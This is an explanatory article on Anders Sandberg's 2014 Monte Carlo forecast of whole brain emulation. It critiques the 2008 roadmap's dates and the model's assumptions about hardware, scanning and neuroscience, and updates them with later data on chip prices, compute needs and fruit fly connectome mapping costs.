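# Sandberg's Monte Carlo model for forecasting whole brain emulation

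## Whole brain emulation and the dates in the 2008 roadmap

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), by Anders Sandberg, is a short working paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. It estimates when a computer could first run a working copy of a human brain, and gives an even chance that this happens before 2064, if it ever happens. An earlier version of the paper used different data on computer prices and gave 2059 instead. The economist Robin Hanson quoted that earlier date on the blog Overcoming Bias.

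Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg's forecast grew out of *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap he wrote with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then the institute's director. The roadmap contained a table of dates, and the 2014 model keeps that table's estimates of how much computing a brain requires but replaces almost everything else.

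### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also matches the internal causes of those results. A system has a state x(t), a rule f that turns that state and the current input into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into an output. A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the original if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

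Taken strictly, the definition would probably rule out emulating a brain, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. A tiny error in the starting state then grows until the model no longer matches the original. The roadmap therefore uses a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Its behaviour is then something the original brain might just as well have done.

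The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

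People easily mistake virtual animals for uploaded ones. In 2026, after researchers released a wiring map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concluded that "We have not uploaded flies." Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available source lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on a single music track and made little use of its visual input.

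Emulating a brain takes three capabilities: scanning it, interpreting the scan, and running the resulting model. Sandberg and Bostrom expected laboratories to scan a brain by preserving it chemically, slicing it and imaging the slices, because they saw no good prospect of scanning a living brain in enough detail. Interpretation turns the images into an inventory of cells, connections and their properties, with a rule for how each part responds to its neighbours. Running the model takes a large computer, plus a simulated body and surroundings so that the brain has something to sense and act on.

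In principle, emulation doesn't require a theory of how brains produce thought, because the behaviour should follow if the inventory is complete and the local rules are right. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that in practice researchers would need some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect and how to test the result.

### How much detail a model needs

Modelling every molecule in a brain would take about 10⁴³ operations a second on the roadmap's estimate, so emulation is practical only if most of that detail can be left out. This requires *scale separation*, which means that a modeller can omit or summarise everything below some level of detail and still reproduce what the brain does. Digital computers have this property, so a programmer can reproduce an old machine bit by bit and ignore the electric currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids lack it because small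 eddies affect the large flow, and a prediction has to include both.

Nobody knows whether brains have scale separation, or at what level. Sandberg and Bostrom mention experiments in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. These experiments give reason to doubt that modelling only large groups of cells would be enough, but they don't show whether the chemistry inside each cell matters too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable cut-off exists.

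The roadmap divides the possibilities into eleven emulation levels, adapted from a hierarchy that John Fiala introduced at a workshop. Level 1 treats the brain as a handful of information-processing modules and level 11 reaches quantum interactions. The forecasts turn on the levels in between:

- Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires, and each connection has a strength that can change.
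- Level 5, electrophysiology, divides neurons into small compartments and follows the voltages, currents, ion concentrations and ion channels in each.
- Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of metabolites, the small molecules of the cell's chemistry.
- Level 7 adds the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes.
- Level 8 adds the ways in which proteins join into larger complexes.

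The finer-grained models further down this list rest on simpler and better-known physics but need enormous processing power. Coarser models need less, but somebody has to work out what a whole cell or region computes.

The workshop took place in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007, with invited experts in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. In an informal poll on the level of detail emulation would require, opinion settled around levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 or 9, even if later ones could use level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain required at least level 4, and that a full account of ion channels, signalling molecules and proteins probably required level 6 or finer.

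This consensus is thin evidence. The roadmap names thirteen participants, who had come to discuss how emulation might be achieved, so they were not a neutral sample of opinion in neuroscience. Yet Sandberg's 2014 model takes its central guess about the necessary level of detail from that consensus, and no measurement has replaced it since. Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the necessary level as an open empirical question, and they point out that the roadmap's estimates of the computing power required span fifteen orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second.

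### A date for each level

The roadmap turns each level into a date in two steps. First, it multiplies the number of things to update by the operations per update and the updates per second, which gives the processing demand in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). Then it extends a price trend forward until one million dollars buys that much processing.

Level 5, for example, requires 10²² FLOPS, because the brain has an estimated 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 10³ operations per step at 10⁴ steps per second. In 2007 a million dollars of commodity computers delivered about 2.3 × 10¹² FLOPS, too little by a factor of more than 10⁹·⁵. In the roadmap, commodity computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, so closing the gap takes about 61 years, until 2068. Supercomputers were improving faster, tenfold every 3.7 years, and on that trend the roadmap's printed date for level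 5 is 2033.

| Level | Processing demand (FLOPS) | Date on the supercomputer trend | Date on the commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6, metabolites | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| 8, protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 | 2100 |

These dates cover only processing. Memory looked easier because, on the roadmap's figures, a million dollars would buy enough storage for level 4 or level 5 by 2019. For a billion-dollar project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates and 19.1 years from the commodity dates. This moves level 5 to about 2022 with supercomputers or 2049 with commodity hardware.

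The table contains two errors. At level 4 the printed factors (10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations, 10³ steps) multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸, which would delay the dates by roughly four years on the supercomputer trend and six on the commodity trend. The larger error is in the supercomputer column, whose dates fit a budget of about $100 million, not the $1 million in its heading. The dates start from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos that delivered about 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008 for roughly $100 million. Level 5 requires seven more factors of ten, which at 3.7 years each takes until the end of 2033. A buyer with only $1 million would have to wait for two further factors of ten, until about 2041. The dates for a billion-dollar project are also too early, because a billion dollars is ten times the starting budget, not a thousand times, so the level 5 date should be 2030 instead of 2022.

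Sandberg and Bostrom offered all these numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates and argued that precision hardly mattered, because a tenfold error shifts the date by only about five years. That is fair for a single tenfold error, but levels 4 and 5 differ by a factor of ten thousand, and levels 5 and 6 by another factor of a thousand. Within the range the workshop favoured, the printed dates run from 2019 to 2087. The two price trends give dates 35 years apart for level 5, and the commodity trend alone puts levels 4 and 6 45 years apart.

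The roadmap concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough. The supercomputer column of its table supports this, but the commodity column does so only for a buyer with close to a billion dollars. Each date in the table depends on an assumed level of emulation, a hardware trend and a budget, and the date alone doesn't show how much it depends on each.

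A date for computing power also leaves out the other technologies that emulation requires. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, objected that most emulation forecasts consider only a fraction of these technologies, and that slow progress in one of the others could delay the whole project. Sandberg and Bostrom discussed scanning and neuroscience at length but gave no dates for them. They expected the most likely constraints to be computing power for real-time emulation and funding for large automated scanning facilities. They also noted that money can readily buy more computers or microscopes but is less effective at filling gaps in the understanding of neurons, which is a good reason to give neuroscience its own timetable.

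### From a table to a distribution

Monte Carlo simulation is a way of calculating with uncertain inputs. The forecaster specifies how likely each possible value of each input is. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results serves as a probability distribution.

The roadmap's table provides enough data for a small example with two uncertain inputs. A die roll determines the level, with two faces each for levels 4, 5 and 6, and a coin toss determines the price trend. Level 5 with the commodity trend gives 2068, and level 4 with the supercomputer trend gives 2019. Over ten thousand rounds, each of the six possible dates comes up about equally often, so emulation arrives by 2042 in about half of the rounds and by 2068 in about five-sixths.

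Relabeling the die so that four faces stand for level 6 and one each for levels 4 and 5 lowers the share of rounds with arrival by 2042 from a half to a quarter. Only the forecaster's opinion about the level has changed, not any fact about brains or computers. A Monte Carlo forecast makes such opinions explicit and shows their combined effect, but it cannot make them better supported.

With six outcomes a pencil would do. Sandberg's model has more inputs, most of which can take any value within a range, and the paper reports 100,000 scenarios, each a complete random draw. Emulation arrives in a scenario once four conditions hold:

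1. Computers are powerful enough to run a brain at the necessary level of detail.
2. Some project has the budget to buy that much computing power.
3. A scanning technology can capture at least one human brain at that level.
4. Neuroscience is good enough to turn the scan into a running model.

The roadmap left the level of detail as a choice of rows in a table, but the 2014 model draws it at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology. The model also draws the budget at random, between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely. The roadmap extended its price trends without limit, whereas in the 2014 model the growth of computing power per dollar can level off, so some scenarios never reach the necessary power. This is why the 2064 median is conditional. Scanning and neuroscience are each given a random date.

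The model finds the hardware date by comparing the processing needed to emulate the brain with the processing the budget can buy each year. Within a scenario, the amount needed is fixed and the amount the budget can buy rises, so the earliest possible date is where the two lines cross. Sandberg credits this intersection method to Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who had attended the 2007 workshop. The level, the budget and the price curve together determine the hardware date, and emulation arrives in the model on the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

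## How the model dates sufficient computing power

The model draws the level of detail, R, from a normal distribution. Sandberg places the mean "somewhere on the detailed electrophysiology side" of the roadmap's scale and sets the standard deviation to one level. If the mean is exactly 5 and the program rounds every draw to a whole level, 38% of scenarios use level 5, 24% each use levels 4 and 6, and 6% each use levels 3 and 7. Other levels are rare.

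The emulation level determines the processing demand, C. The model treats the roadmap's estimate for each level as a single exact number, although the roadmap gave only orders of magnitude.

Because each tenfold range of the budget, B, is equally likely, half of all projects have less than about $32 million. This money pays only for computers, and the model includes no budget for scanning. A project in 2090 draws its budget from the same range as one in 2030.

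The last quantity is M(t), the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. The hardware date is the first year in which M(t) · B is at least C.

Suppose a scenario has level 5 and a budget of $100 million. Level 5 requires 10²² FLOPS, so the project can start once a dollar buys 10¹⁴ FLOPS. With a budget of $1 billion, the threshold falls to 10¹³ FLOPS per dollar, and with $1 million it rises to 10¹⁶. The whole range of budgets therefore changes the threshold by a factor of a thousand. Moving from level 4 to level 6 at a fixed budget changes it by a factor of ten million, so the unknown level of detail matters far more than the unknown budget.

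The calculation assumes one emulation running in real time. A project that accepted a tenth of that speed would need a tenth of the computing power and could start earlier. Sandberg mentions this in a footnote but leaves it out of the model.

### How the program makes a price curve

To produce M(t), Sandberg's program draws N points with replacement from a set of N historical data points on computing power per dollar, so some points appear several times and others not at all. It then fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, to the logarithm of computing power per dollar. Each scenario uses a new sample and so gets a slightly different curve. The paper describes the procedure as based on the jackknife, which leaves out one or a few points at a time, but drawing N points with replacement is the bootstrap.

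The bootstrap shows how much a fitted curve depends on which machines happen to be in the data, but not whether a sigmoid is the right shape. The data also contain little evidence about the height of the ceiling, because computing power per dollar was still rising when they ended. Small changes in the sample can therefore change the estimated ceiling greatly.

In 2100, when nearly all the curves have flattened, the median result is 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) per dollar. The 90% range runs from 1.3 × 10⁹ to 3.0 × 10⁴⁶, a spread of more than 37 orders of magnitude.

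The top of the range is not credible. In another footnote, Sandberg cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a computer using single atoms as bits could perform up to 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram. The 95th-percentile curve reaches 3 × 10⁵² operations a second per dollar, so one dollar would have to buy three trillion kilograms of this atomic computer. Even for a computer operating at the Bremermann limit, a theoretical bound of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, one dollar would have to buy 300 kilograms. The median curve is at least physically possible, since it requires less than a tenth of a nanogram of Lloyd's computer per dollar.

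These absurdly high ceilings distort the hardware date less than one might expect, because a curve usually crosses the required level long before it reaches its ceiling. But the curve's steepness does affect the date, and a curve that ends at 10⁴⁶ has probably been too steep for decades.

### Three hardware curves

In the first versions of the paper, Sandberg ran the model with data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. In version 1.2, he replaced them with data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. In an appendix, he replaced the sigmoid with a pure exponential, which grows by the same percentage every year and never levels off.

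The two data sets lead to very different ceilings. With the Nordhaus data, the median for 2100 is 6.4 × 10⁸ million standard operations per second per dollar, with a 90% range from 77,000 to 4.9 × 10¹⁸. The unit is close enough to MIPS for a rough comparison, and this median is about a trillion times lower than the one from the Koh and Magee data.

The worked scenario requires 10¹⁴ FLOPS per dollar, or 10⁸ MIPS per dollar if one floating-point operation counts as one instruction. The median Nordhaus curve reaches six times that in 2100. Cutting the budget from $100 million to $10 million raises the requirement tenfold, which is enough to put level 5 out of reach. The median Koh and Magee curve reaches almost eight trillion times the original requirement. Yet when emulation does arrive, the Nordhaus curves give slightly earlier dates, partly because the demanding scenarios, which would have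 given late dates, drop out.

Unlike a sigmoid, the exponential fit eventually meets any finite demand, so hardware never rules emulation out. But it puts the typical arrival in the next century, because a single growth rate has to fit the whole historical record, including the decades before about 2000, when computing power per dollar grew more slowly. A sigmoid can be shallow early on and steep in the middle, so it can follow the recent speed-up before it flattens.

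### Can computing stop getting cheaper?

Robin Hanson raised the main objection to the sigmoid in response to an early version of the paper, in which computing costs came close to their final floor by about 2040 and then stayed there. Hanson accepted that physical quantities have limits and that progress could slow. But he found it implausible that the cost of artificial computing would soon stop falling forever while still far above the cost of biological brains, which are themselves far from optimal. He also objected to the fixed range of budgets, which seemed to imply that economic growth would halt.

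One reader replied that Hanson had overstated the conclusion. The model compares a brain with a *simulation* of a brain, and simulating a physical system can take vastly more resources than letting it run. Even a single protein's behaviour is hard to predict. On this view, brain emulation could remain too expensive forever while other kinds of machine intelligence became cheap. The reply makes permanent failure easier to believe at the finest levels of detail, but it is less persuasive for levels 4 and 5, which leave out individual proteins.

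Others in the discussion proposed joining several exponentials, with slow growth before 1940, faster growth afterwards and a third rate still to come. Sandberg explains in the appendix that a modeller can then place the last bend near or beyond the end of the data, where the historical record barely constrains the future rate and nearly any forecast fits equally well. Another suggestion was to set the ceiling using experts' estimates of the upper limit of computing, which would at least have removed the 10⁴⁶ tail.

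In the exponential appendix, Sandberg concedes the first half of Hanson's objection. He calls the sigmoid's built-in minimum cost per operation a pessimistic assumption and adds that a sufficiently rich civilisation might afford vast amounts of computing anyway, but he leaves the budget range unchanged. If budgets grew, emulation would eventually become affordable in the scenarios where it now never arrives, but this could take a long time. At 3% a year a budget takes 78 years to grow tenfold, so a project that needs a thousand times its budget would wait more than two centuries. Hanson's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust the "never" result in those scenarios, but a much weaker reason to expect emulation this century.

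Recent prices also show how easily a sigmoid fitted during a temporary slowdown can level off too early. The research group Epoch AI found that the performance buyers got for each dollar spent on AI chips grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips took over the market.

### A mismatch of units

One number in the paper does not match the roadmap. Sandberg concludes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he describes as roughly a proteome-level simulation, one that tracks protein concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom assign 10²⁶ FLOPS to the proteome level (level 7) in the roadmap. That is about 10²⁰ MIPS, which is lower by a factor of ten million.

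The simplest explanation is that the unit is mislabelled. If the 10²⁷ figure is in FLOPS, it is within a factor of ten of the roadmap's figure. Taken literally, 10²⁷ MIPS would be 10³³ FLOPS, more than even level 9 requires. A normal distribution centred on level 5 would almost never produce a requirement that high in 100,000 scenarios, so a limit there is unlikely to have shown up in the simulation.

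The paper's discussion doesn't settle whether a chart was mislabeled or the program itself compared demands in FLOPS with price curves in MIPS. A wrong label would be harmless, but an error in the program would make every brain require a million times more computing power than the roadmap estimated. If computing power per dollar rises tenfold every six years, this would delay the hardware by 36 years. Anyone reusing the model should check the conversion before trusting its hardware dates.

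### What a dollar buys now

By the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, according to Epoch AI. Dividing by 16 bits per number gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic. The figure has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 36% to 66%, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives that rate. At 49% a year, performance per dollar rises tenfold every 5.8 years. The same rise took 3.7 years in one of the roadmap's two trends and 6.4 years in the other, so the actual rate is closer to the slower trend.

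The worked scenario needs 10¹⁴ FLOPS per dollar, about a thousand times more than these chips deliver. If the trend continues, a dollar will buy that much in about 2044, or between 2040 and 2049 across the confidence interval. The same calculation for other levels and budgets, using the roadmap's demands, gives these dates:

| Level | $1 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking neurons | 2032 | before 2026 | before 2026 |
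| 5, electrophysiology | 2055 | 2044 | 2038 |
| 6, metabolites | 2072 | 2061 | 2055 |

These dates are based on optimistic hardware figures. Epoch AI uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and its prices cover the chip or module without the rest of the server. The supercomputer El Capitan, which Zanichelli and colleagues use as an example of current machines, reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and they put the typical cost of a supercomputer at $600 million. This gives about 3 × 10⁹ FLOPS per dollar for a complete supercomputer, one-thirtieth of the figure for AI chips, partly because supercomputer ratings use more precise arithmetic. Using this figure would add eight or nine years to each date.

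### What a brain model needs now

Estimates of the computing power required have also changed, in the other direction. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing needs of two reference models. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five electrical compartments with explicit ion channels, and its synapses change in strength with recent activity. In the data accompanying their report, the detailed model of a human brain requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS.

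This is about 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for level 5, although both describe electrophysiology. The roadmap's figure is based on 10¹⁵ compartments, each needing 10⁷ FLOPS. The newer estimate is based on about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each needing 8 × 10⁴ FLOPS, and neurons account for just 2% of the total. Most of the difference therefore comes from using a synapse model that needs far less computation.

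At the end-of-2025 price, chips with that much peak performance would cost about $160 million, well within the range of budgets in Sandberg's model. The roadmap's 10²² FLOPS would cost more than $110 billion. If the cheaper model is good enough, the processing date for many level 5 scenarios has already passed.

Nobody has shown that the detailed model is good enough. It leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. It also leaves out long-term changes in synaptic strength, so the emulated person could not form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that the model is not an upper bound, and that highly detailed models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

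Money looks like less of a limit than it did in 2014, at least for projects with a commercial purpose. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, and the largest known AI data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is very roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPS at 16-bit precision, about a hundred times what the five-compartment model needs but only a seventh of what the roadmap requires for level 5. No brain emulation project has access to nearly that much computing power.

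### Memory and communication

The 2014 model includes only processing power. Sandberg argued that storage would very likely be sufficient many years before processing was, which agreed with the roadmap's projections. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude almost the reverse, that for brains the size of a mammal's, the main hardware constraints are now memory capacity and the speed of the connections between chips.

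Processing speed has long grown faster than memory capacity and bandwidth. Peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

For a rough calculation with the five-compartment model, suppose that each of the 170 trillion synapses needs four 32-bit numbers to describe its state. These numbers take up 2.7 petabytes. A conventional simulation updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, so it must read all of that memory 10,000 times a second. An H100 GPU holds 80 gigabytes, reads about 3 terabytes a second and cost about $26,000 in 2025.

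| What the chips have to provide | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, at full 16-bit peak | 14,000 | $0.4 billion |
| Memory capacity | 34,000 | $0.9 billion |
| Memory bandwidth | 9 million | over $230 billion |

On these assumptions, a project that had bought enough processing power would have less than half the memory and a tiny fraction of the bandwidth it needed, but it would still meet the hardware condition in Sandberg's model.

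Better software could remove much of the bandwidth problem. An *event-driven* simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Neurons in the human cortex and hippocampus typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest, so most of the 10,000 updates a second in a conventional simulation are unnecessary. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the method to also reduce computing requirements by a couple of orders of magnitude. It suits simple neurons better than detailed ones, whose voltages change continuously, and keeping track of events takes a lot of computation in large, dense networks with high overall firing rates. The machine must still store every synapse, so it still needs the 34,000 chips for memory capacity.

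Simulations at the scale of a human brain already exist, but they run slowly. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues describe had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. An earlier simulation of the cerebellum alone, with 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, ran 578 times slower than real time. Both used simple integrate-and-fire neurons, and neither reproduced the wiring of an individual brain. They mainly show that researchers can already run networks of this size if they give up real-time speed, an option that Sandberg's hardware date leaves out.

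## Scanning, neuroscience and the resulting arrival dates

Sandberg counts both the scanning date and the neuroscience date from the start of industrial-scale research. Several laboratories were already mapping small pieces of brain tissue in 2014, but he regarded most of that work as exploratory. In the model, the industrial stage begins when researchers move on to scanning at the scale of whole brains, which happens at a random time within 30 years, or by about 2044.

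### Two delays with one starting point

Scanning then takes a number of years drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. About 16% of the draws are negative, and the program removes the minus sign, so −4 years becomes 4. This raises the average to 11.7 years. Sandberg treats scanning as basically an engineering problem and bases the 10-year mean on projects such as the sequencing of the human genome.

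The neuroscience delay covers the software that traces cells in the images, the experiments that establish how those cells behave, and the methods for checking the finished model. Its standard deviation is 30 years, so if the distribution is normal, about two-thirds of the draws fall within a 60-year range, compared with a 20-year range for scanning.

The model assumes that neuroscience eventually succeeds, so scenarios fail only for lack of computing power. Sandberg calls this assumption optimistic, because emulation will never arrive if brains are not computable or if scans miss something essential. He left that possibility out because he saw no way to estimate its probability.

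Emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates. For example, the project from the hardware calculation that needs level 5 and has $100 million might be able to afford its computers in 2044. If industrial research starts in 2030, with scanning taking 12 years and neuroscience 31, the scan is ready in 2042 and the neuroscience in 2061. Emulation then arrives in 2061, and cheaper computers or faster microscopes would not bring it forward. If neuroscience took only 8 years, emulation would arrive in 2044, when the project could afford its computers.

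The last of several uncertain technologies tends to arrive later than the individual forecasts suggest. If emulation requires three independent technologies and each has an even chance of arriving by 2050, the chance that all three arrive by then is one in eight. For emulation to have an even chance by 2050, each technology would need a 79% chance.

The arrival dates of scanning and neuroscience are correlated because the two share a start date, so a late start delays both. Suppose a coin toss sets the start at 2020 or 2040, and each technology then takes either 10 or 30 years, with equal chances. Each has a 75% chance of being ready by 2050. With separate start dates, both would be ready by then in 56% of cases. A shared start date raises this to 62.5%, because an early start guarantees that both are ready by 2050.

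### What the 100,000 scenarios give

Sandberg ran the model with each of the three hardware curves:

| Hardware curve | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Arrivals before 2040 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053 to 2080 | 2.4% | 20% |
| Sigmoid, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047 to 2074 | 10% | 51% |
| Exponential | 2115 | 2101 to 2129 | – | none |

Sandberg concludes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", which is hard to accept. The medians from the two sigmoid curves are only five years apart, but the failure rate more than doubles from one to the other, and the exponential curve delays the median by half a century.

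The medians also exclude the scenarios that fail. In the Koh and Magee run, 80,000 of the 100,000 scenarios succeed, half of them by 2064, so the model's chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%. Interpolation between the published percentiles suggests that the chance reaches 50% only in the early 2070s. In the Nordhaus run, about 49,000 scenarios succeed, half of them by 2059, so the chance of emulation by 2059 is about 25%, and it never reaches 50%.

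The Nordhaus run has the earlier median but gives a lower chance of whole brain emulation in the long term. Counting all scenarios, the Nordhaus curves give a chance of about 5% before 2040, compared with 2% for Koh and Magee. By 2059, the chance is about 25% with Nordhaus and roughly 31% with Koh and Magee.

Even the 40% chance of emulation by 2064 assumes that the scientific problem has a solution. For someone who thinks that is 70% likely, the chance falls to 28%. Sandberg warns against treating the 20% failure rate as a serious estimate, since it follows only from current guesses about brains and computers. If emulation has not arrived by the end of this century, he puts the chance of later success at roughly 10%.

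Later writers have left out some of these conditions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute to the 2008 roadmap a probability of about 50% that whole brain emulation will arrive by 2064. The roadmap gives no such probability. The figure comes from the 2014 model and is conditional on emulation ever arriving. Without that condition, the probability is 40%.

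### Which technology comes last

Among the scenarios that succeed with the Koh and Magee data, hardware arrives last in 56%, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. With the Nordhaus data, hardware arrives last in 32%, neuroscience in 51% and scanning in 17%. These shares must exclude failed scenarios, because 51% of all Nordhaus scenarios fail for lack of hardware but only 32% count as hardware-limited. Hardware arrives last less often with the Nordhaus data because many scenarios in which emulation needs a lot of computing power fail and are excluded. With the exponential curve, hardware usually arrives last.

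Sandberg cares about which technology arrives last because it affects how much warning society would get. If hardware is last, researchers can already emulate smaller animals and are waiting for computers powerful enough to emulate a human, so everyone can see what is coming. If neuroscience is last, a breakthrough could come suddenly, after decades in which outsiders had dismissed the field. If scanning is last, there may at first be only a few scanned brains, each serving as the template for many copies.

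Neuroscience-limited scenarios may give more warning than this suggests. Researchers who understood how to turn a scan into a working brain would probably demonstrate this first on a worm, a fly or a mouse. The length of the warning would depend on how quickly the method transferred between species, which the model does not cover.

#### Overshoot

The limiting technology also determines how many emulations can run at the start. Sandberg measures this as overshoot, the number of real-time emulations that one million dollars of hardware could run when the first emulation arrives. He chose a million dollars because an emulation begins to compete economically with a human worker at about that price.

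In the example above, $100 million buys enough computing for one emulation in 2044, but the neuroscience is not ready until 2061. If computing power per dollar rises tenfold every 5.8 years, it grows about 850-fold by then, and a million dollars buys enough for eight or nine emulations. If simulating spiking neurons (level 4) turns out to be enough, the computing requirement drops by a factor of ten thousand and a million dollars covers about 85,000 emulations. The computer's owner could also use the spare capacity to run fewer emulations faster, as far as a brain's work can be divided among many processors.

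When hardware is the last requirement to be met, overshoot lies between 0.001 and 1 by definition, because the project has just spent between a million and a billion dollars on a single emulation. Overshoot stays below 1,000 in the densest half of all scenarios, but it reaches several billion at the 25% level and 10¹⁶ at the 10% level. At 10¹⁶, one million dollars of hardware would run more than a million emulations for every person alive.

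Such numbers come from scenarios that combine a simple brain, a late breakthrough and one of the implausibly steep price curves. They are less extreme with the Nordhaus data. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible the largest overshoots are. A moderate overshoot can occur without such a curve, as the example shows.

#### Energy

Sandberg separately estimated how much power the computers would use, since buying them is only part of the cost. He fitted sigmoids to historical data on the energy efficiency of computing and combined them with the arrival scenarios. Most of the simulated emulations need far more power than a biological brain, and some need more than the world's present electricity production. Energy could therefore hold back the earlier, hardware-limited emulations, while those that arrive after a late breakthrough in neuroscience may use very little.

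After 2050 many of the efficiency curves approach or cross the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases a bit of information. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each of the 10²² operations a second at level 5 erased one bit, the minimum power would be about 29 watts, not far above the roughly 20 watts a brain uses. Real arithmetic erases many more bits per operation, and level 6 needs a thousand times more operations. To go below the limit, computers would have to use reversible operations, which do not erase information. Cooling them to 3 kelvin would lower the limit by only a factor of 100, and the energy used for cooling would reduce that gain.

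The model draws energy efficiency independently of hardware prices, although the two have usually improved together. It can therefore combine very low hardware prices with very poor energy efficiency, which exaggerates the extremes. Energy costs also have no effect on the arrival date, so an emulation that would need the whole world's electricity still counts as a success.

### Scanning since 2014

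Producing a *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, has become much cheaper. The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 and cost about $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent projects on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron.

Two complete fruit fly maps followed the 2014 paper. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of a female fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. People had spent five years correcting an automatic tracing to produce it. On 3 September 2026, a second group published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord, which contain more than 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the male map the largest brain map to date. Janelia, the American research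 campus that led the work, describes it as fully proofread and annotated in *Male CNS Connectome*.

The map of the male fruit fly took ten years and required 44 person-years of proofreading, according to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour of proofreading per neuron. Schons, project lead of the 2025 report on brain emulation, gives a similar figure of 20 to 30 minutes per fly neuron in the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. A mouse neuron, which is larger and has far more branches, can take 40 hours or more.

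In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for five years, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now considers it possible for about $100 million in five years, though later in the essay he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

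He bases the new estimate on three techniques. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to up to twenty times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can replace electron microscopes. The nonprofit E11 Bio has developed protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinct colours, making them easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, traces neurons and rejects implausible shapes, which cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. Dividing the Wellcome Trust's proofreading bill by 80 gives $90 million to $260 million, so the lower totals are at least arithmetically reasonable.

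But no one has mapped a whole mouse brain this way. When Schons wrote, proofreading was still unfinished for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain from an earlier project. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

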